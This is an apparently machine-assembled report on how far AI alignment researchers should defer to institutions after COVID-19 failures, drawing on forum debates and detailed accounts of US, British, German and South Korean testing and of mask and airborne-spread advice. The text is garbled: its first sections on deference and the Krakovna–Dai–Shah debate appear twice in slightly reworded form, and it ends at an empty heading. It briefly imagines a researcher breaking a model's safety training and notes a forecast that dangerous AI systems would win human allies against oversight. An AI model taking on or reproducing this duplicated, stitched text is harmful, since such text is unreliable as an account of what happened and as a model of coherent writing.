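# How much alignment researchers should defer to established institutions after visible institutional failures

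## What the question is and what deferring means

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Filan (2021), interviewing Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, described Christiano's job as developing ways "to align future machine learning systems with human interests". Most alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes, and a few work alone. They disagree about how far to rely on established institutions. The COVID-19 pandemic deepened this disagreement because health agencies made visible mistakes in 2020 but also had large successes.

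An institution here means an organization whose rules and positions outlast its members, such as a government agency, a university, a scientific journal or a large company. Most researchers face the question in small, practical decisions. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a widely used AI model ignore its safety training. The researcher's employer requires a committee to clear such results before anyone outside sees them. A journal would send the paper to anonymous reviewers. A government institute asks to hear of such findings privately. The researcher knows that institutions with similar committees, reviewers and chains of command failed publicly in 2020, and has to decide whether to follow these procedures anyway.

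The main institutional norms in dispute are secrecy, review, and hierarchy. Secrecy limits who may see a result. Review holds a result back until people who did not produce it have judged it. Hierarchy lets some members of an organization decide for the rest.

### Believing and obeying

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who writes about research communities, defines deferring in *Deferring* (2022) as adopting someone else's view over one's own, or without forming one's own. The question in this report depends on Cotton-Barratt's distinction between deferring because one thinks the other party knows better and deferring because of a formal or social expectation to go along.

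The first of these, epistemic deference, is adopting another party's judgement, or moving towards it, because that party made it. A person can defer in this way while ignoring the other party's reasons or finding them unpersuasive, according to *Epistemic deference*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A researcher who reads an agency's data and is convinced by the data themselves has not deferred. Epistemic deference also comes in degrees. Someone choosing between two jobs may let friends' opinions settle a close call but overrule them when their own preference is strong.

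Practical deference is following another party's rule or decision, whether or not one agrees with it. Philosophers draw the same contrast with the older terms "theoretical authority" and "practical authority". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directives are reasons to act. On the common view, a legitimate directive binds because of who issued it, whatever its content, but only within limits. A manager's instruction can override an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but it may not override the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral.

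The researcher with the unpublished result can believe an institution, obey it, do both, or do neither. Suppose the committee judges the technique too dangerous to release. The researcher might think the committee has overrated the danger and say so, but still hold the paper back. Or suppose the government institute reports that the technique works on most models now on the market. The researcher might believe the report without rerunning any tests, but then post the technique online, ignoring the institute's procedure for private disclosure.

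Epistemic deference makes sense when the other party is more likely to be right. Practical deference can make sense even when the other party is not, because some benefits depend on many people doing the same thing. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a large software project, where the engineers will never agree on every design choice but still need one design to build. So an agency's factual errors are direct evidence about whether to believe its next statement, but only indirect evidence about whether to follow its rules.

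People slip from one kind of deference to the other without noticing. An employee who adopts the boss's working assumption for a project may end up believing it, especially since the boss often does know more. Cotton-Barratt recommends saying openly which kind of deference is going on. For instance, an employee could do the task as instructed while telling the boss that another course looks better. One reader worried that any defence of deferring to authority encourages people to accept what their leaders say as true. Cotton-Barratt replied that much of the damage comes from confusing the two kinds, and that giving them separate names makes them harder to confuse.

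### How the pandemic entered the discussion

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at the AI company DeepMind, compared the pandemic to a slow AI takeoff, a comparison that later discussions took up. "Takeoff" is the field's word for the passage from limited AI to AI that transforms the world. Krakovna used Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano had argued that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one, though not necessarily easier to manage. But it would give institutions time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that a serious problem exists.

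Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all three advantages and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them. Governments had experience with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but failed to apply its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the disease spread in China, but most did not use it to stock protective equipment or build testing capacity. Agreement also came late, and people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. If institutions handled a widely recognized and tangible risk this badly, Krakovna reasoned, there was little reason to hope they would handle a less tangible one well. Unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

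Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime writer on AI risk, replied that even this was too hopeful. Dai expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, and expected dangerous AI systems to find human allies who would obstruct any effective response. Dai argued that better institutions would then require deep reform of democratic politics, and that the easy reforms would already have happened because everyone knows politics works badly. Krakovna's pessimism depended on institutions failing to improve, whereas Dai was "just pessimistic" and had been before the pandemic, which mostly added detail about how coordination fails. When asked whether COVID had changed her own assessment of AI risk, Krakovna called it a "minor update" because the response had mildly surprised her, given what she already thought of institutional competence.

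Christiano moved in the same direction, according to a participant in a later forum debate, who reported that he had described the world's COVID response as a negative update on the feasibility of AI alignment. Another participant argued that the pandemic may well be evidence about whether companies and states will coordinate, for instance by adopting a safety method or refusing to race, but that it has no bearing on the technical question of whether anyone can find such a method.

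How far Dai and Christiano changed their minds depends on what they expected as well as on how the institutions performed. Dai expected failure and so learned little from seeing it, while Christiano's negative update implies that he had some hope they would do better. The size of these updates alone therefore doesn't show how reliable the agencies are.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, agreed that the response to COVID had been worse than it could have been, but he doubted the comparison with AI. He argued that the pandemic created new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the underlying causes of misalignment will probably change little as AI systems grow stronger, so researchers can work on them early. Most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but would be ample for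 decisions that allow several years, though AI may never produce a crisis that forces a decision. Alignment aims to stop a harmful system from being deployed at all, so the fair comparison is with what governments did to prevent pandemics before COVID.

Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, disputed the first of these points. Arnold cited failures that involved nothing new: a regulator hampered the expansion of testing, hospitals did not start reusing protective equipment when a shortage was plainly coming, and lockdowns were delayed by three weeks. Shah conceded that this weakened the argument from novelty but kept the other two. Krakovna replied that pandemics are partly preventable too, through less contact with wild animals and stricter laboratory safety.

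Shah also pointed out that public measures had reduced COVID deaths to a fraction of what they might have been. He argued that anyone who forecasts the handling of AI simply by analogy with COVID should therefore expect people to avert the worst but still suffer a good deal of harm. Shah did not accept that reasoning himself, but I think it was a fair reply to those who pointed only at the failures and predicted more of the same.

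## What the question is and what deferring means

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the introduction to an interview with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Filan (2021) described Christiano's job as developing means "to align future machine learning systems with human interests". Most alignment researchers work in AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes, and a few work alone. They disagree about how far to rely on established institutions. The COVID-19 pandemic sharpened the disagreement, because health agencies made visible mistakes in 2020 and also had large successes.

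An institution here means an organization whose rules and positions remain when its people leave, such as a government agency, a university, a scientific journal or a large company. Most researchers face the question in small, practical decisions. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a widely used AI model ignore its safety training. Their employer requires a committee to clear such results before they are shared outside. A journal would send the paper to anonymous reviewers. A government institute asks to be told of such findings privately. The researcher knows that institutions with similar committees, reviewers and chains of command failed publicly in 2020, and has to decide whether to follow these procedures anyway.

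The dispute is mainly about three institutional norms. Secrecy limits who may see a result. Review delays a result until people who did not produce it have judged it. Hierarchy lets some members of an organization decide for the rest.

### Believing and obeying

In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) writes that people defer when they adopt someone else's view over their own, or without forming their own. They may do so because they think the other party knows better, or because they are formally or socially expected to go along.

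Deferring to another party because it knows better is called epistemic deference. It means adopting that party's judgement, or moving towards it, because that party made it. The EA Forum's *Epistemic deference*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, adds that a person can defer in this way while ignoring the other party's reasons or finding them unpersuasive. A researcher who reads an agency's data and finds the data themselves convincing has not deferred. Epistemic deference also comes in degrees. Someone choosing between two jobs may let friends' opinions settle a close call, but overrule them when he or she strongly prefers one job.

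Practical deference is following another party's rule or decision whether or not one agrees with it. Philosophers have older terms for the same contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, whose judgement is a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. Most theorists hold that a legitimate directive binds because of who issued it, whatever its content. It may still bind only within limits. A manager's instruction can override an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

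The researcher with the unpublished result can show one kind of deference, belief or obedience, without the other. Suppose the committee judges the technique too dangerous to release. The researcher thinks the committee has overrated the danger and tells it so, but still holds the paper back. Or suppose the government institute reports that the technique works on most models now on the market. The researcher believes the report without rerunning the tests, but then posts the technique online, ignoring the institute's procedure for private disclosure.

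Epistemic deference makes sense when the other party is more likely to be right, but practical deference can make sense even when they aren't, because some benefits depend on many people doing the same thing. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a large software project, where engineers will never agree on every design choice but still need to build from one design. So an agency's factual errors are direct evidence about whether to believe its next statement, but only indirect evidence about whether to follow its rules.

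People slide from one kind of deference to the other without noticing. An employee who adopts the boss's working assumption for the sake of the project may come to believe it, especially because the boss often does know more. Cotton-Barratt recommends being open about deferring, for instance by doing the task as instructed while telling the boss that another course looks better.

### How the pandemic entered the discussion

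In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at the AI company DeepMind, compared the pandemic with the arrival of advanced AI. "Takeoff" means the transition from limited AI to AI that transforms the world. Krakovna used Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano had argued that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one, though not necessarily easier to manage. It would give institutions time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that a serious problem exists.

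Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all of these advantages and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them. Governments had experience with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but failed to adapt its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the disease spread in China, but most did not use it to stock protective equipment or build testing capacity. Agreement about the threat also came late, and people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. Krakovna reasoned that if institutions handled a widely recognized and tangible risk this way, it was a bad sign for how they would handle a less tangible one. Unless they improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

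Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, thought even this was too hopeful. Dai expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, and expected dangerous AI systems to find human allies who would obstruct any effective response. Dai argued that better institutions would then require deep reform of democratic politics, and that somebody would already have made the easy reforms, since everyone knows politics works badly. Krakovna's pessimism depended on institutions failing to improve, while Dai was "just pessimistic" and had been before the pandemic, which mostly added detail about how coordination breaks down. When Dai asked whether COVID had changed Krakovna's assessment of AI risk, she called it a "minor update" because the response had mildly surprised her, given what she already thought of institutional competence.

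A participant in a later forum debate reported that Christiano had also described the COVID response as a negative update on the feasibility of AI alignment. Another participant replied that the pandemic may well be evidence about whether companies and states will coordinate, for instance by adopting a safety method or refusing to race. But whether anyone can find such a method is a technical question that the pandemic has no bearing on.

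These reports reflect what each person expected as well as how the institutions performed. Dai expected failure and so learned little from seeing it, while Christiano's negative update implies that he had expected somewhat better. The size of their updates therefore doesn't show how reliable health agencies are.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, agreed that the COVID response had been worse than it could have been but doubted the comparison with AI. He argued that the pandemic created new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the underlying causes of misalignment will probably change little as AI systems become more capable, so researchers can work on them early. Most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for decisions that allow several years,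 though AI may never produce a crisis that forces a decision. Alignment researchers also hope to prevent the failure altogether, so the fair comparison is with what governments did about pandemics before COVID.

Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, disputed the argument from novelty by citing failures that involved nothing new: a regulator that hampered the expansion of testing, hospitals that did not start reusing protective equipment when a shortage was plainly coming, and a three-week delay before lockdowns. Shah conceded the point but kept his arguments about time and prevention. Krakovna answered the prevention argument by saying that people can make pandemics less likely too, by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety.

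Shah also remarked that humanity had cut COVID deaths to a fraction of what they might have been. Anyone who forecasts the handling of AI simply by analogy with COVID should therefore expect people to avert the worst but still suffer a good deal of harm. Shah did not accept that reasoning himself. He offered it as a reply to people who looked only at the failures and predicted more of the same. It is a fair reply to them, and it deserves more weight than the discussion gave it.

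The same events could also support different forecasts. In a 2021 exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, cited the pandemic as an example of general government failure. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that it was also an example of how wary people are of new technology, and that this wariness might one day slow AI. A critic objected that a world that cautious would not have gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Ngo replied that opponents of the research had won a ban, but it did not last.

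Krakovna revisited her post after the Omicron variant appeared and still agreed with it. She added new examples of failure, such as travel bans that countries imposed when Omicron was already spreading inside their borders. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on warning signs like those they have seen before.

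### Three conclusions that people ran together

Such exchanges can easily lead people to three conclusions at once, each of which needs separate evidence: that governments will handle AI badly, that official statements deserve less belief, and that a research field should not copy the norms of mainstream organizations.

The claim that governments will handle AI badly is a forecast about states. One participant in a 2022 discussion argued against treating it as settled, because early responses to COVID ranged from very poor in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan, which showed that sensible policy was possible. The reply was that COVID had been the easier test, since people could picture the danger, had met similar diseases before, and had cheap countermeasures against a virus that could not plan. A version of the forecast associated with Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence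 Research Institute, needs only the premise that advanced AI is a much harder problem than any that governments have solved, so a list of their past successes does not refute it. COVID also adds little support to this version, because the argument depends mainly on how hard AI is.

Whether official statements deserve less belief is a question about epistemic deference, and the answer can depend on the kind of statement. An agency may publish sound figures but draw poor advice from them, and a government may respond badly to correct advice. Krakovna noted that experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years while most governments failed to stock up, which counts against the governments but in favour of the experts.

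The conclusion about norms concerns how researchers should organize their own work. Arnold slid toward it from a criticism of a regulator, suggesting that the regulator's habit of using its one familiar tool to justify its existence could reappear in a department inside a large AI company. That may be so, but Shah doubted that the description was fair even to the regulator, and distrusted any theory in which a small group working full time on a problem is hugely irrational by its own standards.

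Even if governments fail and official statements mislead, secrecy, review or hierarchy may not be the cause. Taiwan's successful health authorities also have ranks and internal sign-off, and a practice that successful and unsuccessful institutions share cannot by itself explain the difference between them. The cause may be something a research group lacks, such as an electorate or a legal monopoly on approving tests, or it may be what Yudkowsky calls inadequacy, where incentives leave known and valuable improvements unmade. A norm can also be useful because it coordinates people, as when everyone who knows of a dangerous flaw keeps quiet until someone has fixed it. That benefit does not require the rule's makers to have better judgment than the people who follow it. The forecast that governments will fail may even give researchers more reason to check one another's work, since no competent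 state would be there to catch their errors.

A field that stops deferring to institutions can still defer to individuals. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on AI risk, recalled in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) that he worked on decision theory in 2016 mainly because Yudkowsky did. He thought the group around Yudkowsky put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build the most dangerous systems, which he called a "correlated failure, caused by deference". Dai objected that Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had been obvious at the time, and that people who meant to spend a career on AI safety could have become experts on those questions themselves. Benson-Tilsen answered that each question could fill a career, so some deference is unavoidable, and that people should at least say when they are deferring. An earlier essay, *Dangers of deference*,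 explains what goes wrong when they don't. People who borrow an opinion without the reasoning behind it can't revise it properly when new evidence comes in, and a group of them counts the same evidence several times. These problems are the same whether the opinion came from a health agency or from one of its critics.

To decide how much to defer, researchers first need to look at the agencies' full record on testing, masks and procurement, including the successes, and check whether the agencies' critics did better. They can then use that record to estimate how reliable the agencies are, and base a rule for deferring on the estimate. They need to apply the rule to secrecy, review and hierarchy separately, because they may have good reason to keep one and drop another.

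## Assessing the record: diagnostic testing

By the end of January 2020, both the United States and Britain had a laboratory method for detecting the new coronavirus, but in the following weeks neither could test most of the people who might have had it. Germany and South Korea did much better with the same kind of test. The lesson for deference depends on whether the science, the manufacturing, the regulation or the laboratory capacity failed, because an agency that runs short of laboratories may still be right about the virus.

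### How a PCR test works

The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, detects a virus by copying a chosen stretch of its genetic material until there is enough to measure. The coronavirus carries its genes as RNA, so an enzyme first makes a DNA version. A machine then heats the sample to separate the DNA strands and cools it so that primers can stick to them. Primers are short pieces of DNA made to match the two ends of the chosen stretch. A second enzyme starts at the primers and copies everything in between. Each round of heating and cooling roughly doubles the number of copies, so thirty rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion (2³⁰).

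A probe, which is another short piece of DNA, makes the copies visible. It sticks to the middle of the stretch and carries a dye and a chemical that keeps the dye dark. When the enzyme reaches the probe while copying the stretch, it cuts the dye loose, and the dye glows.

The doubling makes PCR very sensitive, but it also amplifies even a single stray copy of the target that drifts in from elsewhere in the laboratory. Primers and probes can also stick to one another and produce a glow when no virus is present. Laboratories therefore run controls alongside the patients' samples, including a well of water that must stay dark and a well with a known target that must glow. Another control tests for a human gene, to show that the swab picked up human cells.

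The test kit from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) checked for three stretches of one viral gene. Two of them, N1 and N2, were specific to the new virus, while the third, N3, also matched related coronaviruses so that the kit might still work if the new virus mutated. Under the kit's instructions, a laboratory that detected only one or two of the three within 40 rounds of copying had to call the result inconclusive and repeat the test. A false N3 signal alone would therefore not have given an uninfected person a positive result. Each laboratory also had to show that the kit worked before using it on patients, so a faulty component mainly stopped laboratories from testing.

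### The CDC kit

The CDC gave the job of developing its COVID-19 test kit to a small laboratory that researched respiratory viruses other than influenza. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that the laboratory had two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. It had no procedures for developing or manufacturing test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people on 15 January 2020 and eventually got about 13, some of them part-time.

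The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, authorized the kit on 4 February, a day after receiving the complete application. The CDC began shipping it on 5 February. By 10 February ten public health laboratories had reported false signals from N3, and two days later the number was 26. Six laboratories also had trouble with N1. On 26 February the FDA let laboratories drop N3 if it was the only faulty component, and by 28 February the CDC had distributed a working replacement. The repair took eighteen days from the first reports, while the virus was spreading undetected.

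CDC scientists later looked for the cause in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). They compared primers and probes from the original kits with those the CDC had made earlier to validate the test and, for N3, with a commercial supplier's version. They filled most of the wells with water, so any fluorescence there was a false positive, and then sequenced the DNA that the machine had copied.

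The early N1 material gave no false signals, while N1 from the kits gave them in 2% of the water wells. About a third of the DNA sequences from those false signals matched the viral target except for four single-letter differences, which also appeared in a synthetic piece of DNA that the CDC made around the time it produced the kits. This is strong evidence of contamination, and because the early material was clean, the contamination must have happened later. Lee and colleagues thought it most likely happened in the laboratory that checked the bulk material, where the synthetic DNA was present.

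N3 had a different problem. It gave false signals no matter who made it. In test wells that held water instead of a sample, the early and commercial material gave false signals 0.5–2% of the time, and the kits 97%. The scientists found no contaminating DNA, but they did find N3 primers and probes joined to each other, because one end of the probe matched one end of a primer. They concluded that the design was flawed.

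The flaw explains why N3 could glow without any virus, but not why the kits were so much worse than the other batches. Lee and colleagues said they did not know what caused the variation. They found that false signals became more frequent as the kits aged, and suggested that storing the ingredients together in one tube and then freezing and thawing them made the problem worse. That would explain why the CDC's early trials with fresh ingredients had looked acceptable.

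An FDA official who visited the CDC's laboratories in February 2020 had concluded instead that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacture had caused the trouble. The later study is better evidence about N3, because a batch from an outside supplier had the same fault. Its authors worked for the agency under investigation, but they had little to gain from reporting a design error in addition to a manufacturing error.

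Poor management made both errors harder to catch. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, outside manufacturers could not supply synthetic viral material for at least two weeks, so a CDC laboratory made it alongside the test ingredients, a practice it would normally have avoided because of the risk of contamination. Staff used about four different versions of the quality-control procedure and could not always tell which was current. The CDC shipped kits before it had finished checking them. An unpublished internal CDC review also blamed muddled documents and incorrect checks for the failure to spot the problem.

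The CDC defended itself largely by pointing to its speed. It told the auditors that it had produced this kit faster than earlier ones, although it had decades of experience with Ebola and Zika and much less with coronaviruses. The auditors gave the CDC some credit because the first kits reached 110 laboratories within four weeks of China publishing the virus's genome, some of those laboratories could use them, and the CDC published details that helped others build their own tests. The agency has since set up a board to review each test before it leaves the CDC, with at least three scientists who did not develop the test. It neither accepted nor rejected the auditors' recommendations, but it listed changes it had made in response to each.

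### One authorized test

A faulty kit would have mattered less if other laboratories had been using their own tests. In ordinary times, the FDA mostly let hospital and public laboratories use tests they had developed themselves without prior review. Once the health secretary made an emergency declaration on 4 February, these laboratories needed an emergency use authorization. To get one, a developer has to show a reasonable belief that a test may be effective, whereas full approval requires a reasonable assurance that it is. This lower standard was still a new barrier for laboratories that had been free to use their own tests.

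The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) found that many test developers did not know they could apply for emergency use authorization. Applicants needed samples of the virus to prove that their tests worked. Some samples became available in mid- to late February 2020, but only to certain developers, such as those qualified to handle live virus. Most others had to wait until mid- to late March. Of the 226 surveyed developers who had looked for samples, 173 said that getting them was at least somewhat challenging. Until 29 February, the CDC's kit was the only authorized test in the country.

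Raymond Arnold's complaint about the FDA is fair as far as this rule goes, but the audit suggests that the FDA acted on poor information rather than out of the self-justification Arnold suspected. The FDA believed that dozens of public laboratories were using the CDC's kit. Because it dealt with test developers, not the laboratories that ran the tests, it first learned from the press that far fewer were testing. When it asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC replied that only seven public laboratories were using the kit, but that these and its own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. Three days later, the laboratories' professional association wrote to the FDA's commissioner, asking the agency to let some of its members use their own tests immediately.

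This was a failure of epistemic deference between two agencies. The FDA relied on the CDC to judge whether the CDC's own product was sufficient, and the people who knew otherwise had no regular way to tell the FDA. After the letter, the FDA joined the calls the CDC was already holding with the association.

From 29 February, the FDA let a laboratory qualified for complex work start testing once it had checked its own test and notified the agency, provided that it applied for authorization within 15 business days. Seven laboratories did so within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. The FDA also encouraged the CDC to let other developers rely on its test design and data, and New York State's health department won authorization that way the same day.

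Supply then grew quickly. Manufacturers working under the CDC's authorization released over a million tests in the first week of March, over five million in the second and over ten million in the third. These figures come from a document submitted to a Senate committee, and the auditors did not independently check the FDA's data. They count tests shipped rather than tests performed. American laboratories were running only about 100,000 tests a day by the end of March, because they were short of swabs, chemicals and staff as well as kits.

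The FDA has defended itself by saying that it adapted often. Officials told the auditors that reviewers were on standby on February weekends to handle the CDC's requests. In a later statement, the FDA said that it had adjusted its approach to the public's testing needs from the beginning, and had helped to grant emergency authorizations for over 600 medical devices, more than ten times as many as in all earlier emergencies combined. Much of this is true, but the agency took nineteen days to change the rule after hearing on 10 February that the only authorized test had failed in some laboratories. The auditors also blamed the wider federal government, which had no plan for testing if the CDC's kit failed. The FDA could not have supplied one alone.

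### What looser rules cost

The FDA relaxed other requirements, which gives a rough comparison between more review and less. When patient samples were scarce, it let developers test their products on "contrived" samples, made by adding viral material to human specimens. Contrived samples are less reliable than patient samples. The agency authorized 59 tests on this basis and later sent developers a standard set of material so that users could compare the tests' performance.

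The FDA loosened its rules furthest for antibody tests, which look in the blood for signs of past infection. On 16 March 2020 it let developers sell them without authorization if they had checked the tests themselves, notified the agency and supplied certain information. By the end of April, 164 commercially made antibody tests were on the market under this policy, and some were poor enough that the FDA had to act. On 4 May, seven weeks after the policy began, the FDA started requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization within 10 business days of notifying it.

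These results give evidence both for and against review. Capable laboratories sat idle in February because they needed authorization before they could test, but bad antibody tests got through in March and April after that requirement was dropped for them. The compromise of 29 February let a qualified laboratory start testing at once and send in its evidence soon afterwards, which kept some outside checking without making patients wait for it.

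On 19 August 2020, the health department overruled the FDA and told it not to require review of laboratories' own tests, including those for COVID-19. The law firm Maynard Nexsen said the policy aimed to get tests into use faster, but noted that it also limited the FDA's powers over them. The department later withdrew the policy. Anyone who wanted to defer to "the government" on how much checking a test needs would have had to choose between the department and the FDA.

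### Britain had a test but few places to run it

Britain's main problem was testing capacity. According to a health department statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), public health and hospital laboratories could run around 1,000 tests a day in 2019. At the start of January 2020, there was no test for the new virus and no infrastructure for running one on a large scale.

The Inquiry's seventh report, Module 7, covers testing, tracing and isolation across the United Kingdom from January 2020 to June 2022. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) gives its publication date as 19 November 2026. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* summarized the report as finding that Britain quickly developed a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely. By March it had temporarily stopped most community testing. The government had moved from trying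 to "contain" the virus to "delay" it on 12 March, counsel told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The halt left policymakers with little information about how fast the virus was spreading when they had to decide how strictly to limit people's contacts.

Before the pandemic, a planning exercise about MERS, a more lethal but less infectious coronavirus, had identified the need to scale up testing. When counsel asked why no plan had followed, Ben Dyson of the health department told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the exercise should not be treated as a blueprint, because it had not covered testing on the "industrial-scale" that COVID-19 required. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that officials ignored a plan for mass testing, but it does not explain why Britain entered 2020 without any plan for expanding testing.

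The recovery was fast once the government decided to build several large sites for processing COVID-19 tests. The first of these Lighthouse laboratories opened in Milton Keynes on 9 April. According to a filing to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, laboratory space had not been the only limit, because of a worldwide shortage of the chemicals that PCR needs. Dido Harding, who took over the testing and tracing service in May, told the Inquiry that the existing team had met its first target, 100,000 tests, at the end of April. It did so partly by counting about 40,000 kits that it had sent out but not yet processed. Even without those kits, daily testing had reached roughly eighty times 2019 capacity.

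Cheap rapid tests later brought another large increase in testing. A lateral flow device detects viral proteins on a paper strip in about half an hour and needs no laboratory, though it misses more infections than PCR does. In 2021 the government offered these tests to people without symptoms, first through community schemes and then to everyone. The country recorded well over a million tests on many days that March, a thousand times what its laboratories could have processed two years before.

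A test limits the spread of a virus only if people act on the result, and here the Inquiry was more critical. It found that people who had to isolate received too little money and practical help, and that the tracing apps introduced from September 2020 were hard to use for people with little access to digital technology. The Inquiry also criticized the collection of data. The association of local public health directors agreed, writing in *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* (De Souza, 2026) that poor access to up-to-date figures had made it very hard to see which measures were working. The volume of testing is therefore good evidence that the British state could build a large testing system quickly, but weaker evidence that the system controlled the epidemic.

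### Germany and South Korea

Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry* describes evidence in which lawyers for bereaved British families raised both countries at the Inquiry. Germany had a test first. Christian Drosten's group at the Charité hospital in Berlin designed it using the newly published genome and their knowledge of the SARS virus, without a patient sample. The World Health Organization (WHO) posted the group's protocol on 13 January 2020. A German company made kits, and laboratories across the country, many of them private, could start using the method without waiting for a central agency to supply it. In the week of 16 March they ran about 350,000 tests, or 50,000 a day.

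The Inspector General's auditors found that the United States decided against using the WHO's test partly because the CDC was developing its own at the same time and partly because of American rules on approving tests. That decision was defensible in January, when nobody knew that the CDC's kit would fail, but the lack of an authorized alternative in mid-February is much harder to defend.

South Korea offers the closest comparison with the United States because it also required government authorization for tests. On 27 January its health officials met test manufacturers, asked them to develop a coronavirus test and promised a quick decision. They authorized the first company's kit on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorized the CDC's, and a second company's just over a week later. By the end of February the country was testing more than 10,000 people a day, and by mid-March it could test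 15,000 to 20,000, in a population of about 52 million. South Korea's first approval came no faster than the American one, but the country relied on private manufacturers that could produce in bulk, and it soon had several.

A MERS outbreak killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and the government was heavily criticized for its response, including a shortage of test kits. It then changed the law so that it could authorize tests quickly in an emergency. British officials had studied the same disease in an exercise and also noted the need for more testing, but they did not build the capacity. An institution's past failure can therefore be evidence for or against trusting it now, and a researcher deciding how far to trust it would do well to check what it changed afterwards.

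## Assessing the record: masks and airborne spread

The testing failures were mostly failures to make, approve or process a product. With masks, health agencies told people what to believe and later changed what they said. The mask advice therefore bears more directly on epistemic deference, since most people in early 2020 had little to rely on except what the agencies told them.

### How the advice changed

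On 29 January 2020 the WHO advised that people without respiratory symptoms did not need a medical mask in public, because it knew of no evidence that masks protected them. On 29 February the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks, which he called "NOT effective" at keeping the general public from catching the virus, and warned that a shortage would endanger health workers. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, who headed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said on the television programme *60 Minutes* that people had no reason to walk around in masks. He said a mask might block a droplet or two, but wearers would fiddle with it and touch their faces. He also mentioned the risk of a shortage.

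The CDC reversed its advice on 3 April and recommended cloth face coverings wherever people could not easily keep apart. It specified cloth so that the public would not compete with hospitals for medical masks. The WHO waited until 5 June to advise governments to encourage fabric masks in crowded places where the virus was spreading widely, and medical masks for people over 60 or with underlying illnesses.

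Advice about airborne spread changed more slowly. On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted a "fact check" on social media saying COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". In early July, 239 scientists published an appeal to health agencies to take airborne spread seriously, and within days the WHO conceded that it could not rule out such spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It did not plainly call the virus airborne on its website until December 2021. In April 2024, after consulting public health agencies in Africa, China, Europe and the United States, it replaced its old terms. It now calls everything an infected person breathes or coughs out "infectious respiratory particles", whatever their size, and says they spread "through the air".

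### Three claims about masks

People who say the agencies were "wrong about masks" may be making any of three claims, each with different evidence: that masks protect the wearer, that advising the public to wear them reduces infection, or that officials did not give their real reasons.

Masks that filter well can still fail as a policy, because people wear them under the nose or take them off to eat with friends. They can also do more for a community than for any one wearer, because they catch particles leaving the wearer as well as those arriving. Suppose, to use invented figures, that masks stop 30% of the virus leaving an infected wearer and 20% of the virus reaching a healthy one, and that 80% of people wear them. If people mix at random, transmission falls to (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8), or about 64% of its former level. If each case had led to 1.3 others, it would now lead to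 about 0.83, and the outbreak would shrink. A trial that compared individual wearers with non-wearers would detect only the 20% reduction in virus reaching the wearer.

Adams and Fauci both mentioned the shortage at the time, so they did not hide it. In June 2020 Fauci confirmed to the financial site TheStreet that health officials had been worried about supplies for hospitals. Officials had a good argument about who should get scarce masks, but they deserve criticism for adding the much weaker claim that masks would not help anyone else.

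### What the trials found

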